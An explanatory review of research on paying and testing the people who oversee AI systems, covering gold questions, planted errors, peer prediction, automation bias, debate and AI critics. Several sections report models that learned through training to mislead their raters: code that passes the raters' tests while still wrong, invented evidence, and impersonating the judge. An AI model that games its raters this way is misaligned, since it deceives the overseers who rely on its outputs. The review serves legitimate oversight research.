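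One study finds candidate gold questions with a reward model, choosing the comparisons it scores most confidently, and suggests that experts then filter the list. On most of the six preference datasets, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it scored most confidently. The study then tested 90 contributors on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. Some received gold questions of this kind, and others received items with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The difference in accuracy on ordinary items between contributors who passed every test and those who failed at least one was larger with the realistic gold questions. This is decent evidence that such questions help a developer find careful people. The experiment compared types of question, not sizes of bonus, so it provides little evidence about whether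 money would make the same person more careful.

An invented example shows how large the bonus might have to be. Suppose that judging an item carefully costs a contributor $1 in time and effort, that 5% of items are gold, and that careful work is right 90% of the time while guessing is right 50% of the time. The contributor cannot tell which items are gold and cares only about average earnings. Careful work raises the chance of earning a bonus on any given item by 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.02, so the bonus for each correct gold item must exceed $50 to make up for the $1 cost. For a careful contributor, a $50 bonus averages $2.25 per item across all items.

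Now suppose that the contributor can copy answers from a free model. Copying takes no effort, so the bonus has to make careful work pay better than copying, and the relevant gap is between 90% and the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy without effort | Bonus per correct gold item must exceed | Average bonus per item for careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | $50 | $2.25 |
| 70% | $100 | $4.50 |
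| 85% | $400 | $18 |
| 88% | $1,000 | $45 |
| 90% | No bonus works | – |

A contributor who copied an 85% accurate model would collect $17 of the $18 without reading anything. Using more gold questions does not reduce this cost. If 20% of items were gold, the required bonus would fall from $400 to $100, but contributors would earn it four times as often, so the average payment would still be $18. If the model is 90% accurate, copying is as accurate as careful work, so no payment based on correct answers can make care worthwhile.

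Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence makes it harder to catch contributors who copy a model's answers. The method selects comparisons that a model tends to get right, so a contributor who copies a similar model would pass nearly all of them, even if that model were much less accurate on the remaining items. A test that resists copying needs questions whose answers are certain but which models get wrong, and those are harder to find.

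### When the model is nearly always right

The contributor in the example either thinks or copies, but many contributors see a model's answer and have to correct it if it is wrong. Yin, Su and Li (2026) study this arrangement in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their setup, the model errs with probability p, and a contributor who makes no effort submits its answer unchanged. More effort makes the contributor more likely to catch an error, and full effort catches every error.

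They prove that under linear pay, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. In the earlier example, where checking costs $1 an item and 5% of items are gold, a careful checker gains on average 0.05 × p times the bonus for each item checked. With a 10% error rate, the bonus must exceed $200, or about $10 averaged over all items. With a 1% error rate, it must exceed $2,000, or about $100 per item, and someone who approves everything unread will collect $99 of that.

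The developer could recover the $99 by charging contributors a fee to take the job, much like the cash bond that Miller and Drexler proposed. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay cannot be negative, which seems reasonable for ordinary workers.

More elaborate payment rules help only up to a point. Yin and colleagues prove a weaker lower limit for any rule based on observed accuracy, including gold questions and checks for agreement with other contributors. If contributors are indifferent to risk, this limit grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it still has no ceiling. A developer can save a lot by judging large batches. Suppose it pays one bonus only if all 300 gold items in a batch are right. Someone who copies a model with a 1% error rate passes about 5% of the time, so the bonus has to exceed the total cost of care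 by only a little. However, the developer then needs 300 known answers for every contributor, and more as the model improves, and a careful person who makes one mistake loses the whole bonus.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that a firm might rationally delay adopting a better system, accept its occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to argue similarly that firms may have to trade off the quality of the AI against the effort of the people working with it. On this account, rubber-stamping can be a sensible response to a contract that pays almost the same for approving everything as for checking it, even when workers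 are neither lazy nor too trusting of the AI.

One way to make review cheaper, according to Bastani and Cachon, is to use systems with predictable weak spots. If reviewers know that a model is reliable on contract summaries but poor on tax calculations, they can concentrate on the tax calculations, where errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks, which they call sentinels. In these tasks, the developer shows the contributor an answer it knows to be wrong and pays a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and a careful checker catches every planted error, a bonus just above $20 makes checking worthwhile for a contributor when each check costs them $1. The bonuses average about $1 per item whether the model errs on one item in ten or one in a thousand, and a contributor who approves everything earns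 no bonus. In simulations using survey and protein data, their full method, which also chose which items to send to people, reached the same statistical precision with a budget 70% to 80% smaller than the alternatives needed. The simulated workers responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings with real people could be quite different.

The developer can make sentinels by altering a model's answer or by reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce, but contributors may learn to recognise them. A contributor could also find many planted errors with little thought by running the task through a second chatbot and comparing the answers. Genuine mistakes look more natural, though a newer model may no longer make them.

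The larger difficulty for oversight is that somebody must already know that a sentinel's answer is wrong. Sentinels can therefore keep reviewers alert to the kinds of error that people have caught before, but they cannot test whether reviewers would notice a kind that nobody has yet recognised. The assumption that full effort catches every error is least plausible for these unrecognised kinds.

### Paying for agreement

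Peer prediction is meant to reward honest reports without checking them against known answers. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) outlines the original method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005. The buyer uses each contributor's report to predict what another, randomly chosen contributor will report, and pays the first contributor according to how good the prediction is. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how people's answers are related, each contributor does best by reporting honestly, as long as the others do too.

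That last condition is a weak point because honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and others in which reports carry no information can pay at least as well. For example, if a scheme pays two people whenever their labels agree, and 5% of comments are toxic, they can always get paid by labelling every comment "not toxic" without reading any of them.

A later version called correlated agreement fixes this problem. It rewards two contributors when their answers to the same question agree and subtracts a penalty based on how often their answers to different questions agree. The two people who always answer "not toxic" agree 100% of the time on both the same and different questions, so they score zero. Careful readers agree more often on the same comment than on two unrelated ones, so their score is positive.

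Copying from a model defeats this fix, because two people who copy the same model agree on every question while their answers still vary from question to question, as real judgements would. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call a model's answer a cheap signal, since contributors can get it with almost no effort and it agrees closely with the answers other copiers get.

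Their remedy is for the buyer to label the questions with a model too. The scoring rule then compares how often two contributors agree on the same question with how often their answers match on different questions that the buyer's model answered the same way. Copiers agree equally often in both cases, so their score falls to about zero.

In an invented example, 73% of careful people prefer the same answer to each question, and that answer is equally likely to be A or B. The buyer and the copiers use the same model, which picks the majority's answer 80% of the time.

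| What both contributors do | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, given the buyer's model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the same model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under ordinary correlated agreement, copiers score almost five times as much as careful people. A lone honest contributor among copiers scores about 0.14 against their 0.50, so nobody has a reason to be the first to stop copying. When the scoring accounts for the buyer's model, careful work pays best again, but its score falls from 0.11 to 0.07. If the model always picked the popular answer, the careful pair would also score zero. The adjusted scoring therefore pays people only for what their answers add to the model's, which is close to requiring that a contributor's judgement be informative.

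The guarantee against every form of cheating needs strong assumptions. Once the buyer knows its own model's answer, a copier's answer must reveal almost nothing more about the truth or about other copiers' answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, including GPT-4, and found that it generally failed. Separate answers from the same model were still related after the researchers accounted for another answer from that model.

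A weaker assumption, which requires only that careful people still agree with one another more than copiers agree with careful people or with other copiers, did better. It generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers. Scoring based on it protects against contributors who judge some items and copy or guess on others, but not against someone who forms a judgement and then blends it with the model's answer to raise their score. A buyer who does not know which model contributors use can score them against several candidate models and keep the lowest score.

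Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the contributors in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often each method ranked a genuine contributor above a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons, their method averaged 0.85, while the four alternatives scored between 0.65 and 0.70. The difference was largest in the worst tenth of trials, where the alternatives fell below 0.5 and their method stayed at 0.77. On three datasets about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, however, it beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02.

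These results are encouraging for preference labels, but the models are old by late 2026, and the cheaters did not adapt to the scoring rule. A stronger model that predicts people's choices better would leave less for the method to detect. The method also cannot distinguish, on any single item, a contributor who copies the model's answer from one who reaches it independently.

Having more contributors may not solve the problem either. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, proves that a large and diverse pool can keep honesty worthwhile even when participants start with different beliefs. But a large pool is much less diverse than it looks if its contributors all consult the same chatbot.

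A buyer with some trusted answers may do better to use them directly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers settings such as students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can check a few grades. Paying for agreement with the assistant on checked work, and a flat amount otherwise, gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and needed fewer checks. The result predates chatbots, and spot checks have the copying problem already described. Trusted checks are still better than peer comparison in one respect, because people who copy the same mistake from a model will agree with each other but not with an assistant who knows the answer.

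Zhang and colleagues limit their method to tasks where human judgement is still the standard. If models become much better than people at a task, any agreement between contributors that the model's answers don't explain may come from shared human mistakes. Two contributors who both prefer a confident answer to a correct one would agree more often than the model's answers predict, and the buyer would pay them for that agreement.

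## Experiments on whether human raters catch AI errors

A good contract can make contributors try harder, but effort helps oversight only if people can spot the model's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether they can, using 3,957 questions with known answers. They paid 416 people recruited through Prolific $15 each for a session meant to last an hour, and collected 35,613 judgements. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. Others asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether an agent's activity looked suspicious, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question alone, and their most common answer became the group's verdict. Other groups of three answered the same questions with help from a model.

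The unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Anthropic model in the main comparison, was right on 65.3%. The two were often wrong on different questions:

| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Model wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

On 12.7% of questions, the committee was right and the model wrong, so following the committee would correct an error. Shi and colleagues call this share the opportunity. The risk is the 15.5% of questions on which following the committee would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A developer who always followed the committee would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, lowering accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 62.5%. A perfect selector, which picked the right answer whenever either side had it, would raise accuracy to 78.0%. This potential gain depends on complementarity, which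 means that people and a model make different mistakes, so combining them can beat either alone.

The 78.0% is easy to overinterpret because it includes lucky guesses. About half of the questions offered only two answers, and on such questions a coin toss would be right on half of the model's mistakes. With a model that is wrong 34.7% of the time, the coin toss would have an opportunity of about 17%, which is higher than the committees', but also a much higher risk, at about 33%. A more informative comparison uses only the questions where one side was right and the other wrong. On those, the coin toss would be right about 35% of the time, while the committees were right 45% of the time. The committees' disagreement with the model therefore carried some information about where it had gone wrong, but a developer who sided with them in every such dispute would still be wrong slightly more often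 than right.

People were also better partners for Sonnet than a second model was. On the held-out test questions, choosing perfectly between the answers of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would reach 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the committees. Random mistakes would produce part of this advantage because they don't coincide with anyone else's, but some of the differences look like real skill. When an instruction to the household robot specified the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Some of this was general caution, because people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. People were less suspicious than Sonnet of reports by a simulated stock-trading agent. They correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, but missed four deceptive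 ones that Sonnet caught.

People had less opportunity to correct the AI in an earlier experiment by many of the same researchers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 Prolific participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model scored 68.9%, and the participants' majority vote scored 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which implies that they were wrong where the model was right on about 28%. Many questions required specialist knowledge, such as graduate-level science, that ordinary participants lacked, so a panel of experts might have done much better. People did slightly outscore the model on one of the three sets of questions about deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%.

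### When raters see the model's suggestions

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in them so that raters would not simply pick the one it rated highest. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to the rater.

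With the list of answers, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, but rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right. With the smaller questions, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong, but rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the smaller questions. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop on questions that the models got wrong. With the list, the share of all questions that Sonnet got wrong and committees got right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Always choosing the correct answer when either Sonnet or the committee had it would then give an accuracy of about 72.4%, down from 78.0% without help.

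In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The assistant chose an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone called the second message deceptive, after 22 to 50 seconds. The list of suggestions gave reasons for calling it truthful and for calling it deceptive, and two of the three people who saw the list wrongly called it truthful. Overall, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the list included the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about users' preferences.

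Raters were supposed to settle the uncertain parts by answering Gemini's smaller questions. But on the largest set of questions, which concerned cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers in advance and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the drop. They collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. All the unassisted judgements about the household robot came from only 11 people. The models that gave help also had no web search, whereas the models in the comparison could search on two sets of factual questions, and people working alone may have searched too. This difference in search access probably explains some of the worst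 result, a fall of 26.3 points on one of those factual sets when raters saw the list. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently, but on detailed unsafe plans for the robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

The results fit a pattern called automation bias, in which people defer to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgement. As Shi and colleagues note, researchers documented it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment at Google DeepMind that also found this bias and identified a kind of help that avoided it. Raters checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups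 and varied what each group saw of an AI fact-checker's work. The most informative results came from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

Raters who saw a model's full reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the verdict was right, against 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, who scored 61.5%. Raters who saw only the model's search results and quotations from web pages scored 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The second score was too close to the unassisted one to rule out chance. A model can thus do some of a rater's searching without giving the rater a verdict, at least when web pages can settle the question.

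Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The suggestions did not make people worse at catching errors, unlike in the larger experiment, where they seem to have done so. But most of the benefit came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

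Many contributors also label material that has no single right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment (one with hypotheses recorded in advance) on this kind of labeling, with 410 annotators. They read quotations from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and marked the themes in each. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly.

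The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotations, annotators averaged about 54 seconds per quotation alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Most assisted groups felt more confident in their work and thought they understood the task better. Several labels could be reasonable, so adopting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake, but it made the labels less independent. When Schroeder and colleagues graded a model against the assisted labels, its score rose significantly because the annotators' labels had moved closer to the model's, not because the model had improved.

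### Finding the cases that need a person

One way to limit deference is to have people and models judge separately and decide, case by case, whose answer to use. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checker. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right on only 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct answers.

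The combined score reached 91.3% when raters saw the search results and quotations. Some of the extra gain may have come from practice, because the researchers let people from the earlier rounds take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the method might do worse on new ones. This is still a clear case of ordinary paid raters improving on a model more accurate than they were.

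This success has been hard to repeat on a wider range of tasks. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the best method of choosing between people and GPT-5-mini gained 0.4 points, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. They counted the best-performing selection rule for each combination, which inflates the results, but the average was still 0.3 points below using whichever source was better. Some combinations did help. In one, having the more confident source answer each held-out question raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, compared with the 79.1% that perfect selection would reach.

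These methods depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For GPT-5-mini on the deception questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the figure was about 50%, so its confidence was useless for deciding when to ask a person. Consistency across repeated answers can also mislead. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer each of the five times it was asked, so a rule that accepted consistent answers kept the model's verdict.

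Across the robot and deception questions, three selection methods all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. Two of them used a language model to read each question and decide whether to send it to a person, so the problem is not limited to confidence scores. Sending people only the cases that are difficult for a model would save a developer money, but people would then not see many of the confident mistakes they could have caught.

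### When a model learns from its raters

Uncaught errors do more damage when the developer trains on the raters' verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small language models that are now well out of date. The researchers trained the models with RLHF and showed outputs from before and after training to people who did not know which were which and were asked to judge them.

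Ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before the training and 45.7% of those it wrote after. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. In a separate task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with one trained on general preferences. Each question had only two possible answers, so the 58.5% error rate was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

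In a pilot study, the students usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model during training when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed all the tests the students devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. On the reading questions, the trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

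A developer today could catch many of the faulty programs with a fuller set of automatic tests, and the short time limits made the judges' work harder. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often current models mislead their raters. But whatever the model's age, training on raters' approval does not discourage a kind of error they consistently overlook, and it may reward outputs that hide the error better.

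### Bonuses, checks and attention

Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for accurate verdicts. On reading questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. On programs, a confident correct verdict earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1. Error rates still rose, and because a correct verdict paid at least twice as much as a wrong one, it is hard to attribute the rise to a lack of incentive. But all the judges were offered the same rates, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without the bonuses.

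Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment has the same limitation, although it tested attention more directly. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, at an average of about $40 an hour, to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. Real test scores determined the right answers, and accurate recruiters could earn up to $20 extra. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI advice or advice from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was and had a practice round with feedback.

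Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and followed its advice more often. They also scored lower on a ten-point scale that combined their decisions with their confidence. The difference in decisions alone was small and not statistically significant. The benefit of the weaker system came largely from experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves. This independence was a disadvantage with the perfect system, because they would have done better to follow its advice.

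In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. A recruiter who approved everything the better system suggested would have scored about 85%, so if these figures are right, recruiters wrongly overruled it on at least one application in ten. "Falling asleep" would then describe only part of the problem, because recruiters gave each case less attention but also intervened too often. Collins concludes that a firm should remove the recruiters from a task like this one.

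Collins also points out that the instructions described the two systems in different words, such as "a few mistakes" for one and "some mistakes" for the other, so the effect may come entirely from the wording rather than the systems' accuracy. He expects that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people check a better system less, but weak evidence that a developer should choose a worse one.

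Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people alert, but did not test any. Jain and colleagues ran studies with bonuses, and took the results as a hint that their fact-checking assistant may be of little use to higher-quality raters. This does not show how large a bonus a developer would need to offer to keep raters alert.

Simple attention checks can miss raters' deference to AI suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial. The annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, and AI suggestions did not significantly change the failure rate, even though they shifted the other labels towards the model's. A person can understand the task, pass every easy check and still accept whatever the model suggests on difficult cases. A check for deference would have to include plausible but wrong suggestions, like the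 planted errors that Yin and colleagues tested on simulated workers. The experiments with real raters described above included no planted errors of this kind. They also did not compare people who had to defend their verdicts to a supervisor with people who did not, so they cannot show whether accountability would help.

### From short sessions to a lasting job

Most of these experiments hired people for sessions of between half an hour and three hours, and although some people took part more than once, this is far too little time to become an expert, tire of a job or lose a skill through disuse. Jain and colleagues come closest to observing change over time, because they used the same pool of raters for several rounds. Unassisted raters were right on 75.1% of the fact-checking sentences in the first round and 82.7% in the last. This is encouraging for a permanent role for human raters, although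 weaker raters dropping out could explain some of the improvement. By the last round, showing raters the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Help designed for beginners would therefore need to change as they learned.

Errors were also far more common than they would be in many jobs. Shi and colleagues chose sets of questions on which a model scored below 70%, because people have little to add when it is nearly always right. They rejected two otherwise attractive sets, including one about finding hidden backdoors in programs, because the model scored about 96% on them. Raters who faced an error on about every third question had more reason to keep looking than people who check a model that is rarely wrong.

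Rare errors also make it harder to use a rater's objections. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, unassisted committees corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors but wrongly answered 23.7% of the questions it had answered correctly. If the same rates applied to 10,000 answers from a model that makes one mistake in every 100, the committees would correct about 37 errors and replace about 2,350 correct answers with wrong ones. Fewer than 2% of these changes would be improvements. People would presumably make fewer mistakes on easier questions, which would make the real figures less extreme. But if the model improves and its raters don't, the developer has more and more reason to ignore their objections.

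Researchers can score raters only on questions with known answers, and Shi and colleagues required reference answers that were at least 90% accurate. These experiments also leave out new kinds of failure and questions on which experts still disagree, both of which a contributor in a lasting oversight role would sometimes face. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models improve, so experiments like these may become less practical just as developers need them more.

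A model in use would also change in response to its raters. If a developer trained Sonnet on the 48 unsafe robot tasks that people correctly refused, the next version might refuse similar tasks without human help. A fixed set of questions measures only the mistakes that people can catch in one version of a model.

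## Experiments on helping people judge stronger systems

Even practised raters will fall behind if models keep improving and the raters do not. Researchers call methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves "scalable oversight". Most of these methods give the person something easier to judge than the whole answer, such as a dispute between two models, a list of suspected faults or one question within the person's own field. People could be paid to do any of this judging, so it matters how many people each method would need, what they would have to know and whether developers already use it.

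### Judging a debate

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to know the subject, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this with non-experts. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants recruited through Prolific chose the statement they thought was true and rated their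 confidence. They then read a debate of about 600 words between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

The study covers 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the comparison condition, consultancy, 80 other people questioned a single model that argued for either the true statement or the false one. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

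| | Right before | Switched to right | Switched to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who had been right. The single adviser changed the minds of 41% of those who had been wrong and 44% of those who had been right. Debate therefore seems to have given people information about which side was right. Yet the single adviser raised people's average confidence more, by 16 points compared with 10 after a debate.

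The gain is still modest. The starting score was below 50% partly by design, because about half the group held a false belief about the general topic and the researchers wrote the false statements to fit it. The final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also finished only nine points above the consultancy group, which could be chance, although the difference between the two groups' changes in score is harder to dismiss as chance. The conditions also differed in that debate participants only had to read, while consultancy participants had to think of questions, and average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

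Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions, which would mean that one debate could improve a contributor's judgement on many tasks. They had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different one on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but some of the rise could come from the second question being easier. The reported p-value of 1.0 compares the final score with 50%, so it does not test the rise. Without the correction for multiple tests, it would be about 0.14. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the benefit transfers. Carro and colleagues also note that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question itself. But the uncertainty on that difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is far too wide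 to show that the two are equal.

Groups did somewhat better than individuals. The researchers sorted 216 participants into groups of three who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This reanalysis includes the original 92 people, so it is not separate confirmation. Discussion did not help. When people talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. On this evidence, a developer would do better to hire three people who vote separately than to pay them to discuss the debate, but the group would still be wrong about a third of the time.

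### When a model is the judge

A developer could save those wages by using a weaker model as the judge. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% and made no significant difference to three other commercial models. One of those three, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The commercial models probably knew most of the facts already, so debaters defending false statements had more chances to mislead them than their opponents had to correct them. After debate, all five models were still far more accurate than the human judges. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or a false belief, as the people had, the commercial models' final accuracy was between about 51% and 61%.

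Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in May in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version, a strong model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models they tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the strong model. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

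Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of summarising it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings.

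Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by working through the input that supposedly breaks it, but the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues could not look up a claim about aviation policy. That study also always required one debater to defend a falsehood, whereas the critic in the other study was free to agree. Debate seems to help when it gives judges something they lack and can check. The skill to look for in paid contributors is therefore the ability to check a specific objection. A programmer could do that for code, but most people in a general pool could not.

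Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%.

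The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at great length, which won almost every time in early runs. The researchers then limited it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle error. No people took part. The judge gave eight verdicts on every attempt, far more than a developer could afford to buy from contributors, who could at most check a sample.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their results an encouraging early step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review published in September 2026, more cautiously describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and states that it is too early to rank such methods for agents in production.

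### Editing an AI critic's work

Most of the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. A single critique is cheaper than a debate, and OpenAI had already tested that approach with its own contractors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code.

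Contributors did several jobs in this project. Some inserted subtle bugs into programs that a model had written and explained each one, so the researchers had known faults to grade critiques against. Each bug had to be one that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. This work takes skill, and it gets harder as critics improve because the bugs have to be better hidden.

Other contractors reviewed programs and wrote critiques by hand. They came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. For bugs a model had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews,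 then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

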